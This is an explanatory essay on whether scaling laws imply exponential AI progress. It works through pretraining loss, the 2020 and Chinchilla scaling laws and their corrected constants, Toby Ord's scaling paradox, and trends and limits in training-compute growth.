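# Do scaling laws imply exponential progress in AI? Training compute, training time and capability

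## The claim, the counterclaim and the terms they use

Scaling laws are formulas that relate an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. To find them, researchers train a series of models, each with more computation than the last, measure each one's error in predicting text it has not seen, and fit a curve to the results. For large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, this error falls smoothly as computation increases over an enormous range. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have both said that the discovery of these laws led them to build ever larger models.

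Some people say scaling laws show that AI is improving exponentially, while others say the same curves are flattening, so progress is nearly over.

Amodei holds the first view. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, says that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power", and that more than a decade of evidence supports them. If they hold for another year or two, Amodei expects what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Taken literally, the quoted prediction is that capability grows exponentially with computing power, not with time. But the rest of the essay is about legislatures that need years to act while AI changes in months, so "the exponential" there must mean growth over time. That is a different claim, which also depends on how fast computation grows. By September Amodei had added another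 reason for speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to build their successors. That feedback is separate from the scaling laws, which describe what more computation achieves with a given training method.

The best-known person on the other side is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (19 February 2025), Marcus argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities). Some weeks later, after Meta released Llama 4, he wrote more bluntly in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* (2025) that "Scaling has run out". The view is still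 current. Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford AI100 report* that a panel of experts convened by Stanford's AI100 study concluded in November 2026 that scaling was running short of new high-quality data and that computation for the largest models cost too much.

The popular version of the claim, that a flat curve means the end of progress, is stronger than what either Marcus or the panel argued. Marcus wants a different kind of system, and the panel expects further advances from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The popular version is also hard to reconcile with recent data. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

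### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A token is often a whole word, and sometimes part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities, and a large model has billions or even trillions of them. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities.

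Pretraining is the first stage, in which the model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, because a model that predicts a text well can also be used to store it in less space. A later stage, reinforcement learning, scores the model's attempts at tasks and strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants during this stage.

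Scaling laws describe an error called the pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over all the tokens.

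For example, suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.05, "like" 0.20 and "chocolate" 0.10. The negative logarithms are 3.00, 1.61 and 2.30, and their average, the loss, is 2.30. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 every time would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. Here the perplexity is 10, which means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words. A better model that gives each of the three words twice the probability has a perplexity of 5 and a loss of 1.61. Doubling the probabilities lowers the loss by 0.69, whatever the starting point.

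The loss on real text cannot reach zero, because the same words can continue in different ways. "I really like" may be followed by "chocolate" or "cycling", and no model can always predict which. Researchers call this part of the loss irreducible and the rest reducible, and scaling can shrink only the reducible part. A loss figure also means little on its own, because it depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points to this dependence as an obstacle to comparing models from different companies.

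Training compute, the input, is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is an amount of work, so it does not depend on how long training took. Forethought gives about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, or roughly 70 times more at each step.

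### Four curves and how to read their axes

Much of the disagreement is about the shape of a curve. "Exponential" has an exact meaning, but people use the word for almost anything steep. The table compares exponential growth with the shapes people confuse it with. In the table, x is the input and y is the output, and every row starts at 1.

| Shape | Formula | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 4 | x = 8 | x = 16 | Looks straight when |
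|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = x | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | both axes are ordinary |
| Logarithmic | y = 1 + log₂ x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | only the x axis is logarithmic |
| Power law | y = x^0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 | both axes are logarithmic |
| Exponential | y = 2^(x−1) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 | only the y axis is logarithmic |

The value of x doubles from each column to the next. In the logarithmic row, every doubling of x adds 1 to y. In the power-law row, it multiplies y by 1.41. The logarithmic row is higher at x = 16, but by x = 64 it has reached 7 and the power law 8, and the gap keeps widening after that. In the exponential row, adding 1 to x doubles y, so going from x = 8 to x = 16 doubles y eight times.

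A power law can also describe a quantity that falls as x grows, as loss does. If the exponent is −0.05, each doubling of x reduces y by about 3.4%, and it takes twenty doublings to halve y.

The last column of the table depends on how a logarithmic axis works. Equal distances represent equal additions on an ordinary axis (1, 2, 3) and equal multiplications on a logarithmic one (1, 10, 100), so a straight line means something different on each kind of chart.

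A straight line on ordinary axes means that equal additions to the input bring equal additions to the output. If only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, the input has to be multiplied to get each equal addition. OpenAI published a chart of this kind in 2024 for its model o1, with accuracy on a mathematics contest rising in a neat line against computation. Forethought reads the line as evidence of steeply diminishing returns, because each further point of accuracy multiplies the computation required by a constant factor, so the computation grows exponentially as accuracy rises.

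A straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes represents a power law, because if y = a·x^b, then log y = log a + b·log x, which is a straight line with slope b. OpenAI's original scaling-law charts of 2020 have this form. As Forethought points out, their lines run from one corner to the other only because the axes were cropped to fit the data. According to the axis values on the compute chart, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times more computation.

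Finally, some charts have years on the horizontal axis and a logarithmic vertical axis. If y = a·g^t, where t is time in years and g is the growth factor per year, then log y = log a + t·log g, so a straight line on such a chart means exponential growth. Charts of the compute used for leading models look like this. They are easy to confuse with charts of loss against compute, which also show a straight line on logarithmic axes, but there the line means that loss falls slowly as compute increases by large factors.

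### The argument in four premises

A scaling law therefore does not get anybody to "AI improves exponentially" by itself. The full argument needs four premises:

1. Loss falls with training compute by a stable law.
2. Training compute grows exponentially over time.
3. Lower loss brings greater capability, in a known way.
4. The scale for capability is one on which "exponential" means something.

In symbols, compute is a function of time, C(t); loss is a function of compute, L(C); and capability is a function of loss, K(L). The claim is that K(L(C(t))) grows exponentially in t. Premise 1 specifies L, premise 2 specifies C and premise 3 specifies K, while premise 4 concerns the units in which K is measured. Premises 1 and 2 alone imply only how loss changes over time.

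"Stable" in premise 1 means that a formula fitted to smaller training runs continues to hold for larger ones, whether or not anyone can explain why. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a scaling law may summarise how models behave without giving a complete causal mechanism. In that case, the main reason to extend the curve is that it has held so far.

The second premise is about chips, power stations and budgets, so no experiment on a language model could establish it. Forethought cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third of the previous year's level. Multiplying the fourfold growth by the roughly threefold gain from algorithms gives growth of about twelvefold a year in what researchers call effective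 compute. Anyone who argues from effective compute therefore widens the premise to include a forecast about future research.

Premise 3 has to connect text prediction with everything people want from AI. Raschka says log-perplexity measures next-token prediction rather than success at tasks, but notes that the two still correlate well. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The argument also requires knowing how much better models get as loss falls, not just that they tend to get better. With the same steady fall in loss, progress would stall if K levels off and accelerate if K steepens.

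Of the premises, people most often leave the fourth unstated. Exponential growth means multiplication by a constant factor, so "twice as capable" has to make sense. It does for some measures. A task that takes a person two hours is twice as long as one that takes an hour. Exam accuracy is a poorer candidate because it can double only a few times before reaching 100%. The choice of scale alone can determine whether a trend is exponential or linear. If three successive models have perplexities of 10, 5 and 2.5, perplexity halves at each step, which is exponential decline. The same models have losses of 2.30, 1.61 and 0.92, which is linear decline.

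### What the stall argument needs

The opposite argument uses the same curve, usually drawn on linear axes, where a power law with a small exponent drops steeply and then looks almost level. Its supporters infer from this that AI has nearly stopped improving.

"Flattening" can mean two things. A power-law curve flattens even when premise 1 is true, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before. "Flattening" can also mean that results are worse than expected from the known power laws, and the essayist Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, reserves the phrase "diminishing returns" for this case. Someone who reports a stall in this second sense is denying premise 1 and needs to show a model whose loss lies above the extrapolated curve.

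Even if the loss has flattened, in either sense, the conclusion that capability has flattened too depends on premise 3, as the optimist's conclusion does, and on premise 4 to define what counts as flat. A fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 per token would be hard to see on an ordinary chart. Over a document of a thousand tokens, though, that fall adds up to 100, so the probability the model gives the whole document rises by a factor of e^100, a number with 44 digits. Neither figure measures how much better the model has become at a task such as repairing software.

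Sceptics' arguments bear on different parts of the chain. The AI100 panel's worry about the cost of computation concerns premise 2, since compute could stop growing even if the law relating it to loss still held. On Llama 4, Marcus quotes the AI writer Andriy Burkov, who observed that 30 trillion tokens of training text and 2 trillion parameters had not made a model without reasoning training better than smaller models with it. This comparison is of abilities and includes no loss figures. Llama 4's loss could have been exactly what a scaling law predicted, so concluding from the comparison that "scaling has run out" means inferring loss from capability, the reverse of premise 3.

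## What scaling laws predict about loss

The best-known scaling law of 2020 implies that halving a language model's loss takes about a million times as much training compute. Under the 2022 law that largely replaced it, the figure is about 90 times, or about 50 after a later correction. Most of the gap arises because the 2020 law describes the whole loss, while the 2022 law describes only the reducible part, so the two laws disagree less about premise 1 than they appear to.

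### The law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large set of transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and it included Dario Amodei. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss followed a separate power law for each resource, provided the other resources were plentiful:

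- L = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- L = (D_c / D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the training data
- L = (C_c / C)^0.050, where C is the training compute, spent as efficiently as possible

N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants that set the height of each line. Their values depend on how the text is split into tokens, so Kaplan and colleagues attach no deeper meaning to them. People argue about the exponents, which set the slopes.

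With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 times the compute. Using the paper's constant, C_c = 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), the formula gives a loss of 6 at about 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ petaflop/s-days and a loss of 3 at about 0.089, which agrees with the values Forethought read off the chart. The compute needed to halve the loss is sensitive to the exponent. Before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates), the team measured an exponent of 0.057, which lowers the multiple to about 190,000.

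The formula sets no minimum loss, so with enough compute it predicts a loss close to zero, which is impossible because real text is never fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends "must eventually level off" and estimated roughly where. Their recipe for efficient training put most of any new compute into bigger models and only a little into more text, so at some point the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that much text. The two predictions cross near 10⁴ petaflop/s-days (about 9 × 10²³ FLOP) at a loss of about 1.7, though the team thought these numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way.

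A second halving of the loss, from 3 to 1.5, would need about 93,000 petaflop/s-days, which is past the crossing. The million-fold figure therefore describes one halving, by small models, early in the curve. Another million-fold increase in compute might not halve the loss again.

### Chinchilla and the floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with one equation:

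L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss for this text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however good the training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the three terms are about 1.69, 0.09 and 0.14, for a total loss of 1.92. The first term, the floor, makes up almost nine tenths of the total.

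The equation has two inputs, N and D, while premise 1 is about one, compute. To get from two to one, suppose a developer always splits a compute budget in the best way. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Two of the six are the multiplication and the addition that each parameter takes part in when the model makes a prediction, and the other four go into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. So C ≈ 6ND, and for a fixed budget D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the equation gives

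reducible loss = A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the first term and increases the second, because a bigger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The minimum is where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which works out as

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

At the best split, then, the two terms stay in a fixed ratio, and both have to shrink at the same rate as the budget grows. Zhao derives from this condition that N should grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting that N back into A/N^α gives a term proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and putting D back into B/D^β gives the same power. The result is a law in compute alone:

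L = E + K·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

K is another constant, and γ determines how much more compute it takes to halve the reducible loss. Halving that loss requires halving both terms, so the parameters have to grow by a factor of 2^(1/α) and the tokens by 2^(1/β). With the unrounded exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, that is 7.7 times the parameters and 11.4 times the tokens. Compute is proportional to their product, so it has to grow 88-fold.

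Developers cared less about γ than about how to split compute between model size and training tokens. For ten times the compute, the 2020 recipe called for a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's use of the same training schedule for every run, which made shorter runs look worse than they had to. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reproduced the disagreement just by including or excluding the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

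DeepMind tested the new advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of that size and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of a large and varied test collection. Much of the industry then changed how it trained models, and people still call the equation the Chinchilla law.

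### The corrected constants

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) supported the recommendation but found different constants. The team had no access to the original data, so they recovered it from a figure in the original paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They fitted the same equation to 240 of these points and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

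One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it reached the best fit. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print added a further error, shifting the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The problem was visible in the paper itself, because the published constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla used 20. The corrected constants imply about 20. They also suggest that a well-balanced run could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

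The table gives the compute exponents and their consequences.

| Fit | Exponent | What it describes | Reduction from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | whole loss | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.155 | reducible loss | 30% | about 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | reducible loss | 34% | about 49 times |

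The last figure is imprecise. If α and β were both one standard error higher or lower, it could range from about 40 to about 60.

The million and the 50 can describe much the same curve, so the first row is easier to reconcile with the other two than it seems. If only the reducible part of the loss shrinks, the whole loss falls more slowly, and its slope at any point is γ multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. At 10²⁰ FLOP, which is within the range of the 2020 experiments, both versions of the Chinchilla law give a loss of about 2.55. The reducible share is 34% with the original constants and 29% with the corrected ones, so the slope of the whole loss is about 0.052 or 0.051, almost exactly the 2020 exponent. The match is probably part luck, because the two teams used different text and counted parameters differently.

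With the corrected constants, the newer formula gives a loss of 2.31 for a well-split budget of 10²¹ FLOP. Half of that is about 1.15, which is well below the floor, so under this formula no amount of compute would halve the loss. The 2020 formula predicts that a million times the compute would be enough.

### How far the fits can be trusted

The next table applies both sets of Chinchilla constants to increasing compute budgets, each with the best split between parameters and tokens. The reducible part of the loss is in brackets.

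| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.30 (0.60) | 2.31 (0.49) |
| 10²² | 2.11 (0.42) | 2.14 (0.32) |
| 10²³ | 1.99 (0.30) | 2.03 (0.21) |
| 10²⁴ | 1.90 (0.21) | 1.96 (0.14) |
| 10²⁵ | 1.84 (0.14) | 1.91 (0.09) |
| 10²⁶ | 1.79 (0.10) | 1.88 (0.06) |

At 10²¹ FLOP, where there were plenty of experiments, the two predictions differ by about 0.01. At 10²⁶ they differ by 0.09, and the original constants predict a loss below the corrected floor of 1.82. So curves that nearly match over the measured range can differ in whether they allow a given loss. The estimates of remaining reducible loss differ even more. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the original constants give about 50% more than the corrected ones.

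These numbers describe only one kind of model, trained with one method on one body of text. Zhao and Ren (2026) stress in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that an exponent applies to the family of models and the range that researchers measured. A different dataset can change both the floor and the slope. Even for one family, the power law covers only the middle of the curve. With very little data, a model can hardly do better than a best guess, so the loss starts on a plateau. At the other end of the curve, the loss levels off at the floor.

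*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained on very little text, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words. For one of them, a power law with a floor accounted for 96.5% of the variation in loss, but a straight line against the logarithm of the number of words balanced fit and simplicity better. When the researchers left out one data size at a time and predicted it from the rest, the power law came close for at most two of the eight sizes. They do not rule out power laws under other training conditions, but their result is a good reason not to trust a power law just because it fits the existing data closely.

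The floor causes the most trouble because nobody can observe it. Researchers have to estimate it together with the exponent, so an error in one distorts the other. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, leaving out the floor can easily produce an exponent less than half the correct value.

The exponent may also change along the curve. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, trained models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters and described their losses with a broken power law, which adds two power laws and a floor:

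L = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

Here a is the floor, and e is another constant, not the number 2.718. The term with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so the other term gradually comes to make up most of the loss above the floor, and further reductions require more compute than expected from the early slope.

The biggest of these models took roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, about 25,000 times less than GPT-4, so any flattening of the slope among them happened far below the scale that matters to the argument that scaling is running out. A slope from small models may not carry over to bigger ones. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had already noticed a slight bend in their own curve and warned that small and large models led to different projections.

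Predictions also depend on the choice of equation. The Chinchilla law adds a model-size term and a data term. The 2020 paper's equation added the terms first and then raised the sum to a power, so the effect of each depended on the other. *Skaling* (2026) combines that dependence with the separate exponents of the Chinchilla law. On one set of runs, this hybrid had about a third of the Chinchilla law's error when predicting larger models, and less than half when predicting the effect of more data. For the farthest predictions, the two were about equally accurate. Barkeshli and colleagues would drop the Chinchilla equation altogether, because a small neural network predicted their losses better. Statisticians call it the Rashomon effect when several models fit the same data about equally well, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines it as a problem for estimating scaling laws.

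Predictions are also subject to measurement error. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) works out how an error in one measured loss affects a prediction at larger scale. An error in the middle of the range only moves the fitted line slightly up or down, but an error at either end tilts it, which matters more the farther out the prediction is. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found their data compatible with an optimum anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

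Still, careful extrapolation over a moderate distance does work. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a prediction made from small runs and then tested on a 7.4-billion-parameter model, at eight times the largest compute in the fit. The loss fell on the predicted curve. This is encouraging for premise 1, but eightfold is much smaller than the roughly 70-fold increases in compute from one GPT model to the next.

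A theory that explained the power laws would make longer extrapolations safer, but the existing explanations compete and none is established. One attributes the power laws to the data, in which some words and facts are common and most are rare. Word frequencies, for example, follow a power law known as Zipf's law. Zhao and Ren show that if a model learns the common things first, the loss from everything it has not yet seen can fall as a power of the amount of data. A geometric explanation compares learning to covering a surface with ever smaller tiles. A surface with more dimensions needs more tiles for each gain in precision, which makes the exponent smaller. Zhao describes a related idea, in which a model learns strong patterns first and then a long tail of weaker ones. Power laws in the data may help set the exponent, but they cannot be the only source of the power law in loss. Barkeshli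 and colleagues trained small transformers on random walks through a random network of about 8,000 points, and the loss followed a power law even though neither the network nor the walks contained one.

### Toby Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people have misinterpreted these curves. In an essay for Forethought, he calls AI scaling both "shockingly impressive" and "shockingly unimpressive", because progress has been remarkable but the resources behind it have grown far faster than any standard measure of quality. Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, 1/L, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Under the 2020 law, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, data as the 11th and parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists would rarely consider a method practical if its resource requirements grew that fast. Ord concludes that the laws are proof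 of "poor but predictable scaling".

The 20th power depends heavily on that definition of accuracy. When loss halves from 6 to 3, accuracy doubles on Ord's measure. But loss is an average negative logarithm, so e^(−L) is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the right token. That probability rises from 0.25% to 5%, a twentyfold gain for the same million-fold increase in compute. The 20th power is calculated correctly, but there is no particular reason to care about accuracy defined that way. Neither measure is the true accuracy, and neither shows how well a model can do anything except predict text.

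Kaplan and colleagues give a better reason to doubt ratios of the whole loss. Suppose someone adds a string of random tokens to every test passage. No model can predict them, so every model's loss rises by the same amount, say from 2.0 to 4.0 for one model and from 1.9 to 3.9 for a better one. The better model's advantage falls from 5% to 2.5%, although neither model has changed. The irreducible loss of real text dilutes the comparison in the same way. The team therefore suggested that a model's distance from the irreducible loss might be more meaningful, and that even a small decrease in that distance could improve quality significantly.

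Ord's method gives much less dramatic results when applied to the reducible loss. Compute then grows as roughly the 5.6th power of accuracy with the corrected constants and the 6.5th with the original ones. Ord argues that the Chinchilla results make matters worse, because their curve bends towards even poorer returns on logarithmic axes. But a floor on the loss produces such a bend by itself. The total loss becomes harder and harder to reduce as it nears the floor, though the reducible part may still be following a power law.

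So Ord's paradox becomes milder but remains, because a sixth power is still very steep. With the corrected constants, removing 90% of the reducible loss would take about 400,000 times the compute.

Returns like these may still be valuable, because the comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla suggests that a small fall in loss can come with a large gain in ability. On a test set of Wikipedia articles, Gopher had a perplexity of 7.75 and Chinchilla 7.16, which is a fall in loss from 2.05 to 1.97, or about 4%. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the score rose from 60.0% to 67.6%. Hoffmann and colleagues caution that Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained some of the test text, so the two models' losses are not perfectly comparable. One pair of models can't establish how loss relates to ability in general, but this pair shows that a test score can improve by a larger percentage than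 loss does.

Ord would not object to much of this. He accepts that the practical and financial value of AI may grow far faster than the technical measures, and he thinks this is why Amodei and Sutskever were so impressed. They saw that companies could afford to spend thousands of times more on training, and that the result might justify the cost. Ord's complaint is about progress per unit of compute, and progress per year can still be fast as long as budgets keep growing.

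The claim in Ord's essay that has aged worst is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a constant factor but leave the scaling behaviour unchanged. That may be true of most improvements, but there is now evidence of exceptions. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* compares standard training with a method that enlarges the model during training, and the new method has a better exponent. Standard training needs 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss at 10²⁰ FLOP, and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The fitted curves give a factor of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP, though this extrapolates over almost four orders of magnitude. Researchers can therefore improve the exponent, but the advantage grows by only about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute, so lowering the loss still requires steep increases in compute.

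## What follows when compute grows exponentially

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Combining this growth with the loss law shows what premises 1 and 2 imply together.

Exponential growth in compute means C(t) = C₀·e^(gt), where C₀ is the compute today, t is time in years and g is the growth rate. For fivefold growth a year, g = ln 5, or about 1.61. The Chinchilla law for compute, L = E + K·C^(−γ), then becomes

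L(t) = E + R₀·e^(−γgt)

where R₀ = K·C₀^(−γ) is the reducible loss today. The reducible loss decays exponentially, and the total loss sinks towards the floor, E. With the corrected exponent of 0.178, the reducible loss falls by 25% a year and halves every 2.4 years. With DeepMind's original exponent, halving takes 2.8 years.

The yearly improvements shrink in absolute terms. The corrected constants give a reducible loss of about 0.09 for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. From there, fivefold annual growth in compute would lower the loss by about 0.02 in the first year and by less than 0.002 in the tenth, when compute would be almost ten million times greater. On a chart with linear axes, progress would appear to stall even though both premises hold exactly. Steady growth in compute can't explain an acceleration like the one Cotra and Denain found at OpenAI in 2026, which requires faster growth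 or a change in how the company trains its models.

### One loss curve, three kinds of score

Whether capability grows exponentially depends on how its score, S, is related to compute. There are three simple cases:

- If S is logarithmic in compute, S = a + b·ln C, then S = a + b·ln C₀ + bg·t, which is a straight line over time.
- If S is a power of compute, S = a·C^p, then S = a·C₀^p·e^(pgt), which is exponential growth.
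- If S levels off at a maximum, as a percentage does, it typically traces an S-curve over time, slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

Different measures of the same model can follow different trends as compute grows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a task has n steps, one mistake ruins it, and the model gets each step right with probability e^(−r), where r is the reducible loss. The chance of finishing is then e^(−rn), which can never exceed 100%. The longest task the model finishes half the time has n = ln 2 / r steps, and this length grows as a power of compute because r falls as a power of compute. The error rate per step is roughly r, so log₁₀(1/r) roughly counts the "nines" of reliability (99% has two nines, 99.9% has three). That count rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

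The table starts from a reducible loss of 0.1 and applies the corrected exponent and fivefold yearly growth.

| | Now | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (now = 1) | 1 | 25 | 625 | 15,625 | 390,625 | 9,765,625 |
| Reducible loss | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Nines of reliability per step | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
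| Success on a 50-step task | 0.7% | 6% | 20% | 41% | 60% | 75% |
| Longest task at 50% success (steps) | 7 | 12 | 22 | 39 | 69 | 122 |

The number of nines rises linearly, the success rate follows an S-curve, and the task length grows exponentially, doubling every 2.4 years. The example is idealised, since real agents can notice and fix their mistakes, and an unexpected word is not always wrong. But it shows that the loss law and exponential compute don't determine the shape of the capability curve on their own.

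Real measurements also show all three shapes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines results from 38 tests into a single capability score, which rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Within two families of models, the time horizon rose roughly as a power of compute. The score on any single exam has to level off by 100%.

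### How fast training compute is growing

Epoch AI gives the fivefold figure a 90% interval of four to six, which implies that reducible loss halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The recent part of the trend is the least certain, because companies publish little about their newest models. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, the fivefold average since 2020 may overstate how fast training compute is growing now.

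Training compute is growing because developers spend more and chips are improving. The cost of training a frontier model rises about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance each dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 1.49-fold a year. Multiplied together, these give compute growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured trend. An older Epoch AI analysis, using models since 2018, instead divides the growth among the number of chips per run, which grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs (1.53-fold) and the speed of each chip (1.41-fold). These multiply to about 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 measured directly, because not every figure is available for every model. The extra spending largely pays for more chips and longer runs, so the two breakdowns describe the same growth.

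None of these numbers follows from a scaling law, which would be just as true if budgets had stayed at their 2020 level. Budgets grew because companies expected the results to be worth the money and investors agreed. Scaling laws helped persuade both.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Much of that compute serves customers or runs experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. A company could therefore train much larger models for a while by shifting compute from other uses, but it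 would have to give up experiments.

### What could slow the growth

Money is probably the hardest limit on compute growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. This leaves them room to grow faster than the industry, but if they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

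After that, they could grow only as fast as the total supply. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and it would have to more than double annually to sustain fourfold growth, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It does not expect growth to stop suddenly, because chips would keep improving and even flat spending would keep adding to the stock of compute.

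Growth in the total supply of computing power has already slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, but since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute also slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the reducible loss would take 4.2 years to halve instead of 2.4.

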